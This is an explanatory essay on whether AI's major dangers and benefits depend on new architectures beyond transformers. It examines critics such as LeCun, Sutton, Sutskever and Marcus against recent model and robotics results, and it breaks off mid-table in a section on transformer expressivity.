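# Do the Dangers and Benefits of AI Wait for New Architectures? The Claim and Its Use in Forecasting

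## What does the claim say, and what counts as a current architecture?

Most of what people call artificial intelligence (AI) today, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, runs on large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a large neural network that first learns to predict the next piece of text and then usually gets further training for dialogue, reasoning and action. A model's architecture is its structure, meaning how its parts connect and how information passes through them. Nearly all LLMs have architectures descended from the transformer, a neural network design introduced in 2017. Many researchers and commentators believe that LLMs have a built-in limit. Some draw a further conclusion, the deferral claim, which is that the major dangers and benefits of AI will not arrive until systems go well beyond current architectures.

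The claim matters most in forecasting. Forecasters who accept it can treat present systems as useful but ordinary software and leave both catastrophe and abundance out of their forecasts for the next decade. Otherwise, they have to include both and estimate when they could happen.

### Three statements in one

The deferral claim combines three statements:

1. The limit: today's systems are limited in kind.
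2. The need: the large dangers and benefits require what lies past that limit.
3. The distance: getting past it is far off.

A system is "limited in kind" if more data, computing power or tuning could never give it some ability it lacks. Making a telescope larger, for example, lets it show fainter stars but will never let it record sound. When a chatbot fails at a task, the failure alone doesn't show whether the system could never gain the ability this way or just hasn't gained it yet, so observers have to argue from theory or past trends.

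Deferral follows only if all three statements hold. If the limit is not real, scaling, which means adding computing power, data or parameters without changing the basic design, might be enough to bring the large effects. If the limit is real but the large effects don't depend on overcoming it, they could come from limited systems, since a system that never matches a person at most things could still write malware or replace call centre staff. If the limit is real and the effects do depend on overcoming it, the solution may still be close. Should a laboratory find it in three years, a forecaster who expected decades without large effects would be almost as wrong as if there had been no limit.

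The whole claim is true only if all three parts are. Someone who assigns 80 percent to the limit, 80 percent to the need given the limit, and 80 percent to the distance given both should therefore assign the whole claim 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. Even if one part is false, the large effects would not necessarily come sooner, because cost, law or slow adoption could still delay them.

New architectures might also be needed for AI's benefits but not for its dangers. Developing a drug takes reliable work over a long series of steps, while a fraud pays even if only one recipient in a thousand believes it.

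### Who holds which part

People who accept the limit often reject one of the other two parts. One example is Peter Voss, an entrepreneur who says he helped coin the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2002. AGI usually means a system that matches people at most cognitive work, but in *LLMs are not the Path to AGI* Voss also requires the system to learn incrementally, in real time and by itself, to do any cognitive task that a competent person can do. He thinks such systems would bring "radical abundance". He thinks current models cannot, because they are "read-only at runtime", meaning that their weights, the numbers set in training that determine what the models compute, stay the same while people use them. Voss therefore accepts the limit, and he accepts the need where benefits are concerned, but he rejects the distance. His essay ends by presenting the design of his own company,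 Aigo, as "the direct path to AGI".

Voss's definition of AGI requires learning in real time, which excludes any model with fixed weights. Whether abundance requires AGI in that sense remains an open question. Voss also calculates that a model with 95 percent accuracy per step completes an eight-step task correctly only 66 percent of the time. The arithmetic is correct, but error rates can fall gradually, and at 99.9 percent accuracy per step the same task succeeds 99 percent of the time. To show a fundamental limit, Voss needs a reason why the error rate cannot fall that far. His reason, which experiments would have to test, is that the models cannot tell good data from bad or examine their own processes.

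Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist, thinks the word AGI covers two different things. In *Retiring “AGI”* he calls one economic automation and says that current models have already started on it. The other is a human-like mind, which would have continual learning (lasting learning from new experience after initial training), simulate outcomes privately before acting, and keep its goals for years. Kanan argues that automation systems will never grow into such minds, which need "a different stack", and he expects the first such mind by the mid-2030s. He therefore thinks that AI can have economic effects without a new architecture, but that the dangers of a machine with its own goals depend on one and are about a decade away. He fears misuse, over-reliance and the concentration of power from today's systems.

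One of his arguments for the limit is that an LLM acts only if developers connect it to tools and grant it permissions. Without that software, the model only turns text into text. This is true of the model alone, but developers routinely connect models to tools, and the dangers and benefits come from the combination.

In *The AI Race*, Jérémie Sublime (2024), of the Paris engineering school ISEP, defines current architectures much more broadly, as all deep neural networks, including the programs that beat champions at Go and StarCraft II and those that generate pictures. He argues that a network of fixed design gains less and less from further examples until it stops improving, though he states this without deriving it. He thinks AGI is very far away, but that some dangers of AI do not depend on new architectures. The danger of the models "does not lie in their supposed intelligence", he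 writes, and he attributes it to their shortcomings and misuse: disinformation, lost office and call-centre jobs, confident false answers, and a society that forgets basic skills.

### How a current system handles a request

All three authors rely on facts about how these systems run. The Chinese company DeepSeek documents its models in unusual detail, and its report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives enough numbers to follow one request through its larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

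A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Each unit in a layer multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds them up and passes the result through a simple function to the next layer. Deep learning is the use of networks with many such layers. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights. During training, a program compares the network's output with the desired output, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error (a process called backpropagation), and shifts every weight slightly to reduce it.

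In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text. DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents. Its engineers then trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, first on good examples and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Finally, the engineers trained a single model to match the specialists, after which its weights stay fixed.

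Suppose somebody asks how many days lie between 3 March and 19 November. Software splits the question into tokens from a vocabulary of about 128,000, and the model turns each token into a list of 7,168 numbers. The lists pass through 61 layers, each with two stages. The first stage is attention, the mechanism that defines the transformer. For each token, the layer computes three more lists: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, turns the results into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. In the 2017 form, token t receives the sum of a(t,s)·v(s) over all tokens s up to its own position, where a(t,s) is proportional to exp(q(t)·k(s)/√d), q, k and v are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. This is how the list for "November" gets information from "March" and "days". The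 second stage processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, software picks one and adds it to the text, and the calculation runs again for the next token.

A model can generate other text before its answer. A model trained in reasoning first generates a chain of thought, intermediate text that counts up the days month by month, and each new token can draw on all the text so far. Or it generates a command, such as a line of code that subtracts one date from the other. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts, runs the code and pastes the result, 261, into the text. The model then continues from there.

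The commands a harness will execute determine what an AI with tools can reach. Sublime calls it "absolutely impossible" for an AI to connect to systems it was not meant to reach, because a network's input and output layers have a fixed format. V4-Pro's output does have a fixed format, one token out of 128,000 at a time, but a string of tokens can spell any command, so his argument fails when the model has tools.

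A conversation does not change the model's weights. Kanan compares an exchange to a growing Word document that never enters the model. The documentation of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, another open-weight model (one whose weights anybody can download), gives an example. A user asks for three random numbers, and the model lists five in its chain of thought but gives only three of them in its answer. When the user asks for the other two, the model can supply them only if the developer's program sends the old chain of thought back with the new question.

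Voss attributes the fixed weights to the transformer because, he says, its kind of backpropagation "inherently requires batch training". But backpropagation can train nearly any neural network, and the transformer's structure doesn't prevent further updates during use. The practical obstacle, which Voss also mentions, is catastrophic forgetting, in which partial retraining can erase what the model learned earlier. Fixed weights are therefore mainly a result of the training method, and it is an open question whether solving the problem also requires a new architecture.

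### Four degrees of "beyond"

Critics who ask for something beyond current architectures can therefore mean changes of very different size.

| Degree of "beyond" | What changes | What stays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A larger model | The amount of data, computing power and parameters | Architecture and training method | The same design with ten times the parameters |
| A new training method | What the weights learn from, and how | Architecture | Reinforcement learning on top of pretraining |
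| A new architecture within deep learning | How the parts connect and pass information | Layers of weights that learn from errors | Mamba, a design with a running summary in place of attention |
| Something other than deep learning | The mechanism of learning itself | Possibly nothing | Systems of explicit symbols and rules |

Sublime wants something other than deep learning, and draws a family tree of AI methods that puts deep neural networks and symbolic systems on separate branches. Voss's "neuro-symbolic" design combines neural networks with explicit symbols, so it departs at least partly from deep learning. Kanan's requirements could be met within deep learning. Yann LeCun, the best-known critic of LLMs, proposes an alternative that is still deep learning.

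In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) instead make a single distinction, between "evolutions" of the current paradigm and a "paradigm shift". They describe the current paradigm as large transformers that are pretrained on human-made text, put through several stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then frozen, with chain of thought, document retrieval and tools added on top. They see "relatively broad consensus" that this paradigm will not reach human-level AGI. But they class most of what they find missing, such as longer memory, continual learning and sound decisions in interactive settings, as evolutions, because large research communities already work on it with leading models. They reserve "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes, such as spiking neurons or analog computing. The distinction does not depend on whether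 the architecture changes. They mention Mamba, which drops attention, in their discussion of evolutions, and their examples of a shift include pretraining by reinforcement learning, which could leave the transformer as it is.

The consensus they describe, that today's recipe is not enough, supports the claim of a limit but not the deferral claim, because someone can agree with it and still expect the missing pieces within a few years.

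The reasoning models of 2024 are hard to classify. OpenAI's o1 was the first to become widely known. Developers used reinforcement learning to train these models to produce long chains of thought before answering. DeepSeek's engineers credit such models with "a new paradigm of test-time scaling", in which results improve with the computing power spent on each answer. Genewein and colleagues count chain of thought as part of the current paradigm. Kanan sees nothing fundamentally new and writes that even a hidden scratchpad comes from "the same next-token machinery".

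These people agree on the facts but focus on different parts of the system. The layers still form a transformer, but training has a new source of data, since the model now learns from its own graded attempts as well as from text that people wrote. The calculation behind an answer also no longer has a fixed length. V4-Pro puts each token through only 61 layers, but a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens adds up to 610,000 passes through a layer, and every new token can draw on the ones before it.

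On the scale of four degrees, the reasoning models belong under new training methods, since they use a current architecture. They can also be a new paradigm, because a paradigm includes the training method and the source of data as well as the architecture. Whose forecast looks correct still depends on which label is used. A critic who said in 2023 that LLMs would never reason without something new can say that o1 is something new, while a believer in scaling can say that o1 is a transformer doing what the critic had ruled out. To make such a forecast testable, the forecaster has to say beforehand which degree of change would count as new.

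### What has changed since 2017

The architecture itself has changed too. DeepSeek's engineers write that V4 retains the transformer. It does have a transformer's overall structure, with 61 layers that each apply attention and then process each token separately, but much within that structure is new.

The second stage of each layer is now a mixture of experts. In the original design, every token passed through all the weights of a layer. Each layer of V4-Pro has 384 alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router selects six of them for each token. One additional expert processes every token. Only 49 billion of the model's 1.6 trillion weights, about 3 percent, are used for any one token. This design lets a model have many more weights without a proportional increase in the computation per token.

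Attention has changed more. The 2017 form compares each token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A million tokens require about 500 billion comparisons in every layer. DeepSeek's V4-Pro reduces this computation with two kinds of layer that mostly alternate. One kind condenses every four tokens into a single entry, runs a lightweight scoring pass over the entries, and applies full attention only to the 1,024 that score highest. The other condenses every 128 tokens into one entry, which leaves fewer than 8,000 entries for a million tokens, and attends to all of them. Both kinds also attend to the latest 128 tokens uncondensed. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the computation per token that its predecessor V3.2 needed, and 10 percent of the memory for earlier text. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical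 Report* (2026) describes a related method in which each token attends to only 2,048 positions, however long the text. The company reports no loss of quality on long texts in its own tests.

Other designers have removed the lookup over earlier tokens from most layers. A layer with linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it with every token, so processing the millionth token takes no more computation than the tenth. Because this summary inevitably loses detail, these models keep some ordinary attention layers. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model, gives a ratio of three linear layers to one ordinary layer, and puts the memory and computation for a million tokens at about a quarter of what ordinary attention in every layer would take. Because of the change, only about 2.3 percent of the new model's weights could carry over from its predecessor,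 which fits Sublime's remark that a new architecture means starting training over.

Kimi K3 has nearly the same ratio. Moonshot AI lists 69 layers that use its own attention variant, Kimi Delta Attention, and 24 that use a fuller kind. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, classes the variant as hybrid linear attention and places the fuller layers at roughly every fourth position. Moonshot advertises a "New Architecture", while *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, classes the model as a mixture-of-experts transformer. Both descriptions are defensible. About three quarters of the layers lack attention in its 2017 form, but the model still predicts the next token, learns by pretraining and reinforcement learning, and keeps its weights fixed in use.

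Moonshot AI claims in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that these structural changes, together with better training and data, raised scaling efficiency about 2.5-fold over Kimi K2. This is the company's own figure, and it does not separate the effect of the architecture from the effects of training and data. A gain of this size would not be unusual. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold every year, mostly through "many incremental changes that stack up".

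So far, architectural changes have been piecemeal and have mostly reduced the compute needed for the same kind of calculation. This matters because processing long texts with less compute allows longer chains of thought and longer tasks. But none of these changes provides the lasting learning that Voss and Kanan find missing. DeepSeek's engineers themselves list online learning, a form of continual learning, among "future paradigms".

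All this detail comes from companies that publish their weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about the inside of their leading models, and Sublime complained in 2024 that most companies keep their training data and processes secret. Calling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a current architecture is therefore partly an assumption, though a reasonable one. Moonshot AI concedes that Kimi K3 trails both models overall, but the gaps in its published comparison are often small. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Kimi K3 scores 67.5 against 70.0 for Fable 5 and 73.0 for Sol. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it scores 93.5 against 92.6 and 94.1. If documented designs come this close, the closed models' lead can be explained without a secret new architecture. But this infers design from results, and the inference weakens as the lead grows.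 If one of these companies had already abandoned the transformer, outsiders might not know, and its successes would be evidence about new architectures rather than the transformer.

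## Which abilities do critics say today's systems lack?

Critics who think today's systems are limited in kind usually name an ability the systems lack. Yann LeCun names prediction of the physical world, Richard Sutton learning from experience after training, Ilya Sutskever learning from few examples, and Gary Marcus reliable reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Few people deny that these gaps exist, but there is dispute about whether they are gaps of kind or only of degree. A gap that keeps shrinking from one model to the next while the basic design stays the same is probably one of degree. To show a gap of kind, a critic needs to identify a mechanism that rules the ability out, or show that results stay flat while models improve.

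### Predicting the physical world

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years and left in November 2025 to found AMI Labs. He grants that LLMs write good code and will become more useful, but The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes him as adding that "it’s not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". He thinks LLMs need a world model, an internal representation that lets a system predict what will happen next. AP's *All the world’s a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building ‘physical AI’* (2026) quotes him as saying that it enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions".

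An LLM can give every possible next token a probability, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. A model that predicts pixels also has to deal with details that nobody could foresee, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree. That example comes from Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, a Meta paper that LeCun co-wrote. Their remedy is a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which LeCun proposed in 2022. It predicts an abstract description of the missing part of a scene and ignores the pixels. V-JEPA 2 learns in four steps:

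1. Software cuts a video clip into small blocks, each two frames long and 16 by 16 pixels wide, and hides some of them.
2. One network, the encoder, turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers. These lists are the abstract description.
3. A second network, the predictor, receives the lists and the positions of the hidden blocks. It predicts the lists that the hidden blocks would have produced.
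4. A copy of the encoder processes the whole clip and supplies the correct lists. The training program adds up the differences and adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce them.

Training minimises |P(m, E(x)) − E′(y)|, where x is the clip with blocks hidden, y is the whole clip, m marks the hidden positions, E is the encoder, P is the predictor and E′ is a copy of the encoder. If the encoder gave every clip the same description, the predictions would be perfect but useless. To prevent this, training does not correct the copy directly, and the copy's weights follow a running average of the encoder's.

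After training the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, the researchers froze it and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of video from a robot arm, together with the arm's movements. The predictor uses the current scene and a proposed movement to predict the encoder's description of the next scene. A person sets the arm a task by supplying a photograph of the desired result. Software tests 800 possible movements in the predictor, keeps those whose predicted results come closest to the photograph, and samples new movements similar to them. After ten rounds, the arm makes the chosen movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again. Each movement takes 16 seconds to plan.

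Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, running each task ten times in each lab. The arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 percent of trials, and did the same with a box in 65 percent. Octo, a model that learns by copying demonstrations, succeeded in 15 and 10 percent. But the researchers had to try several camera positions by hand before one worked well, and they gave the system two intermediate photographs for each pick-and-place task. Predictions also became less accurate the further ahead the system predicted, which resembles the compounding of errors that LeCun criticizes in LLMs.

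Meta researchers have since scaled up the approach. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors of up to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. The prediction error L fell smoothly with computing power C, following L = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C), where E is the error that no amount of computing power removes. Given a single photograph of the goal, the largest model controlled a real robot arm that grasped an object in 67 percent of trials, lifted one in 50 percent, and completed pick-and-place in 27 percent. Its prediction error was already close to E, so more computing power would help little without better data or training. Training on longer predictions lowered E, so E depends on how the model is trained.

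LeCun's remedy changes what the model predicts and what it learns from, so despite its name it is closer to a new training method than a new architecture. Both networks in V-JEPA 2 are transformers, and so is RoboJEPA's predictor. Developers can also add the idea to existing designs. In *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026), world-model training raised a robot model's success rate from 45.0 to 58.8 percent over four tasks with 40 trials each.

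AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion at a pre-investment valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. By mid-November 2026 it had announced no product, model or benchmark result, and its leaders did not expect to have anything to sell for about five years, according to FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting service. The company may be keeping quiet partly by choice. Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas* reports that Michael Rabbat, a co-founder, told a conference panel that AMI would talk about its work when it was ready. FutureSearch gives AMI a 15 percent chance of beating leading LLM-based systems on any recognised test before 2028. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, calls the two approaches "complementary", a much milder view than LeCun's.

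#### Cars and household robots

LeCun likes to cite tasks that machines still cannot do. When Elon Musk declared on 22 November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied that "we still don’t have level 5 self-driving", although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that robots cannot match what an eight-year-old does without training (El Cronista, 2026).

LeCun is right that cars have not reached level 5, which means driving without human help in all conditions. Waymo's cars drive with nobody at the wheel, but only in areas the company has chosen. They have covered more than 200 million miles, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer. But the article classes Waymo's models as non-LLM systems. They already learn from real and simulated driving, which is roughly the kind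 of experience LeCun wants machines to have. Their shortcomings are therefore weak evidence against next-word prediction and better evidence that deep learning in general needs a lot of experience.

The argument's claims about robots have become outdated faster than the rest. In June 2026, AP reported the roboticist Martial Hebert's remark that chatbots can't pick up a coffee mug. By November, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues had connected Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to a robot arm at Apple (*On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, 2026). They gave Claude camera images, control of the arm and a way to run code, but no ready-made skills such as grasping. Claude wrote some code, looked at what happened and wrote more. Over 12 tabletop tasks, it succeeded in 104 of 108 trials, including all nine in which it had to nest cups inside one another. Of two specialist robot models, FLUX 3 Action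 succeeded in 49 trials and π0.5 in 30. The comparison slightly favours Claude, because it could restart the arm after a controller error, while such an error ended the specialists' trials. Without restarts, Claude succeeded in 94 trials.

In one trial the arm had to put a bowl on a plate, but the bowl lay upside down on a bin and was too wide to grip. Claude slid the plate against the side of the bin and pushed the bowl off the edge onto the plate. This is hard to explain unless Claude could predict some of the consequences of its own actions, which is what a world model does by LeCun's definition.

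However, Claude was slow. It took an average of 280 seconds to complete a successful trial, including 211 seconds of reasoning, while FLUX took 44 seconds. The test also covered only twelve tabletop tasks, a small part of what an eight-year-old can do in a kitchen. In a simulated test of 120 tasks, Claude's success rate fell from 82.8 to 36.8 percent when the researchers replaced the images with written descriptions. This supports LeCun's view that words carry too little information about physical scenes, but leading LLMs no longer rely on words alone.

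The same simulated test suggests that the gap is one of degree. With the same harness, the older Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 35.2 percent of trials and Opus 5.5 in 82.8 percent. The harness also affects the score. Another team, using a different harness, had measured Opus 5.5 at 25.3 percent on 30 of the 120 tasks. A forecaster who saw only that result could easily have mistaken a poor connection between the model and the robot for a limit of the model.

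#### World models inside language models

Some researchers have looked for world models in the networks themselves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal numbers. When they changed those numbers to describe a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new position.

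Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, reported a less favorable result for a transformer trained on New York taxi routes. The model nearly always proposed legal turns, but the street map implied by its answers contained streets that do not exist, and it navigated much worse when the researchers forced detours.

Training on next-token prediction can produce a working internal model, but good predictions do not guarantee that the model is correct. Both networks were small and learned from a single kind of sequence, so the results may not apply to Claude. Still, they are evidence against the claim that next-token prediction rules out a world model. Taken together with the robot results, they suggest that the gap LeCun describes is real in speed, breadth and robustness, but has not been shown to be a difference in kind.

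### Learning from experience after training

Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In the 1980s he and Andrew Barto described temporal difference learning, in which a system improves its predictions by comparing each one with the next. Suppose a program estimates its chance of winning a game. After one more move it knows slightly more, so it shifts the old estimate towards the new one:

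V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the reward the program predicts from situation s onwards, r is the reward it just received, s′ is the next situation, α sets the size of the correction, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. The program can make corrections before the game ends, and it never has to stop learning.

An LLM doesn't correct its weights while in use. Sutton argued in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that LLMs are a dead end for a similar reason. He thinks they learn what a person would say but don't learn from what happens in the world afterward. He proposes an agent that learns throughout its life from the results of its own actions. Reinforcement learning on graded attempts partly answers the objection, because the model learns from the results of what it tried. But that learning stops when the developer releases the model.

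An LLM can still pick up new information within a conversation. If a user explains the rules of an invented card game, the model can play it. This learning happens inside the context window, the stretch of text that the model can process at once. It needs no training and takes effect immediately, but the knowledge is lost once the text is gone. Changing the weights would make the knowledge last without the model having to reread the text, but it can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning.

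In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own study material about a passage, then changed the model's weights by training it on that material. The model later answered 47.0 percent of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it, compared with 33.5 percent after training on the passage alone. But as the researchers repeated the process with further passages, the model got worse at questions about the earlier ones.

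Bagherieh and colleagues avoided the problem by not changing Claude's weights. Instead, they gave Claude a folder that it reads before each attempt and can rewrite afterwards, and tested it on 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Without the folder, Claude succeeded in 26.4 percent of attempts. It then practised each task up to 48 times, told only whether each attempt had succeeded, and saved notes and code in the folder. After practising, it succeeded in 84.1 percent of attempts on arrangements it had not practised. The researchers ran the practice five times per task and evaluated the most successful run, so a single run would probably produce somewhat worse results.

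Their second experiment comes closer to what Sutton asks for. Claude attempted each of the 42 tasks once, in random order, and carried one folder from task to task. By the end, its success rate across all the tasks had risen to 57.6 percent. Along the way it improved on tasks it had not yet attempted, and the new lessons did not erase the old ones. Although this was a single run in one order, a system with fixed weights learned from experience and retained what it learned.

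The notes also worked for other models. Claude Haiku 5.5, a weaker model, reached only 19.8 percent after its own practice but 42.7 percent with Opus's notes. People cannot pass on a skill so easily. But the weaker models' poor results with their own notes show that having a folder for notes is not enough. The model also has to work out what went wrong and write useful notes, which stronger models do better.

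Sutton is therefore right that a deployed LLM differs in kind from a learner whose weights keep changing, but this does not show that an LLM cannot gain the ability to learn continually. On the tasks tested so far, notes provided much of the learning that Sutton attributes to changes in weights. Notes may work less well for skills that are hard to put into words, or for years of experience that would fill more text than a model can usefully read. Forty-two short tasks in a simulator cannot settle that question. Of the four gaps, continual learning remains the most likely to need a real change in how models are trained.

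### Learning from few examples

Sutskever's criticism carries weight partly because he co-founded OpenAI and his work on the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012 helped start the era of large neural networks. He now thinks that scaling is over as a research strategy and that "it’s back to the age of research again, just with big computers", as Transformer quotes him. In an interview with Patel in November 2025, he said that models are far worse than people at generalising, or applying what they have learned to new cases. If so, models need many more examples than people to reach the same skill, and researchers have to find out what principle of human learning is missing.

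The best-known numbers come from driving. Florida requires learners to log 50 supervised hours before getting a licence, according to the same article. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 1,500 miles. Waymo's 200 million miles are more than 130,000 times as many, and the company's systems have driven billions more in simulation. With LeCun's figure of 20 hours, the ratio rises to over 300,000.

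These ratios overstate the gap. Waymo's total includes ordinary service and grows with every trip, so it does not measure how much driving the system needed to learn. The company also has to prepare for rare accidents that most new drivers will never meet. The teenager, meanwhile, has already spent about 99,000 hours seeing, moving and judging distances, assuming 16 waking hours a day for 17 years. LeCun himself stresses this kind of experience. In July 2026 he argued that a four-year-old has seen more of the world than the biggest chatbot (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). By that reasoning, the 20 hours behind the wheel are only the last stage of the teenager's learning.

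V-JEPA 2 also had a long general education followed by brief practice, which makes it a fairer comparison in some ways.

| Learner | General experience | Practice at the task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 17-year-old | About 99,000 waking hours | 20 to 50 hours of driving | Drives a car |
| Waymo's system | Not comparable | Over 200 million real miles and billions of simulated ones | Drives without a person in chosen areas |
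| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1 million hours of video | Under 62 hours of robot video | Picks up and places a cup in 80 percent of trials |

Measured this way, the machine had about ten times the teenager's general experience and a similar amount of practice, but it achieved much less, since moving a cup is far easier than driving through a town. People still learn more from each hour, though the gap is far smaller than 130,000-fold. LeCun's remedy has not yet closed that gap. RoboJEPA learned from 6,692 hours of recorded robot action, over 100 times as many as V-JEPA 2, and still failed at most pick-and-place attempts when it had only one photograph to work from.

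LLMs have the same weakness in pretraining. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need nearly 190,000 years to get through the text DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. But after pretraining, LLMs can learn from very little. One of Apple's simulated tasks required the robot to take a mahjong tile and stand it at the end of a row. Nobody told Claude that the tile also had to be the right way up. Claude compared the last camera image of a failed attempt with that of a successful one, noticed that the red symbol was at opposite ends, and wrote down how to tell which end was the top. After one more round of practice and a second lesson, about the gripper, every practice attempt succeeded. On arrangements it had not practised, success rose from 10 to 100 percent.

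The evidence shows that today's systems need far more examples than people do, but no one has found a minimum number below which they cannot learn. Stronger models also gained more from the same practice, as one would expect if the gap is one of degree. How much the gap matters depends on the field. Developers can generate unlimited practice in programming or mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but not in rare diseases or wars. They can also copy a trained model to every car in a fleet, while each teenager has to learn to drive from scratch. A system that learns very inefficiently can therefore still have large effects.

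### Reasoning on unfamiliar problems

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for over 25 years that neural networks handle cases similar to their training examples well and other cases unreliably. An experiment in his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) shows why. A network is trained to copy binary numbers, but only on even ones, which all end in 0. A person asked to copy 1111 does so easily, but the network tends to answer 1110, because the weights leading to its last output were trained only to produce a 0. A one-line computer program that returns its input copies 1111 correctly because it applies the same rule to any value.

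Marcus therefore wants to combine neural networks with symbolic programs. In such a neurosymbolic system, the network recognises patterns and handles messy input, and the programs apply explicit rules.

Recent robot tests support his diagnosis for some networks. π0.5 produces the arm's movements directly from images and instructions. It had trained on demonstrations of the original tasks, but it succeeded in only 34.9 percent of attempts on LIBERO-PRO, a simulated test that changes the positions of objects and the wording of those tasks. Bagherieh and colleagues also gave FLUX 3 Action vaguer instructions on the set of 120 tasks, and its success rate fell from 42.9 to 28.4 percent.

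General models that write code did much better. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, using the same harness as Claude, succeeded in 95.2 percent of attempts on LIBERO-PRO without any demonstrations. On the 120 tasks, vague instructions lowered its success only from 85.6 to 84.0 percent. These systems look a lot like what Marcus recommended. The LLM interprets the images and the request, then writes a program that calculates positions and angles. The software that runs the program follows explicit rules, which work for numbers that never appeared in training.

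In a July 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus argued that models with code interpreters owe much of their progress to the symbolic part. Believers in scaling can answer that the interpreter is an old, ordinary tool and that the neural network does the hard part, which is deciding what program to write. The Apple results support both views. Claude Opus 4.5 had the same interpreter as Opus 5.5 and succeeded less than half as often, so better networks clearly matter. But the experiments did not test Opus 5.5 controlling the arm without code, so they cannot show how much of its success it owed to the interpreter.

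Who gets the credit matters little for the deferral claim. If a bare network cannot follow rules reliably and a code interpreter can make up for it, then the network had a real limit for which a remedy was readily available. Developers added the interpreter through the harness and kept the transformer.

Combining a neural network with an interpreter does not solve everything that Marcus complains about. An interpreter runs a program whether or not the program fits the problem. In almost all of Gemini's failures on one part of LIBERO-PRO, the model stopped because it treated the task as finished. A human review suggested that it had read the instructions in reasonable ways that the scoring software did not accept, so these cases are weak evidence against its reasoning. They do show that a mistake would now occur when the model turns a situation into a program, a step that no interpreter can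 check. Marcus could still be right that models do this badly when a problem is unlike anything in their training. Tabletop tasks are a poor test of this because outsiders do not know what Anthropic and Google trained their models on. So far he has identified a real weakness of neural networks working alone, but has not shown that networks with tools have the same kind of weakness.

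## Do mathematical results prove a ceiling?

Unlike an experiment on current models, a theorem could show that no model of a given type will ever succeed at a task. Sceptics draw on three formal arguments of this kind, about what a transformer can compute at all, whether language models can ever stop making things up, and whether small errors must ruin any long task. The dispute is mostly about the assumptions behind the mathematics, and whether they still hold once a model can write out its reasoning and use tools.

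### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer processes all the tokens of its input at once, which makes it fast to train on many chips. But it has the same number of layers however long the text is, which limits how many operations can each depend on the result of the one before.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) turned this observation into a theorem by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that work on zeros and ones. It proved that a transformer which answers in a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC0. These are the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers of gates, however long the input gets. The number of gates can grow no faster than some power of the input's length, and each gate can compute AND, OR or NOT, or check whether at least k of its inputs are 1.

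TC0 includes multiplication, division and counting votes. It probably excludes many problems in which each step needs the result of the one before, such as solving large systems of linear equations. But nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) still lists the question as open. If the two classes are equal, the theorem rules out very little of practical interest.

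#### Following five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row and somebody reads out a list of moves. To find the final order, a person would write down the row after each move:

| Move | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
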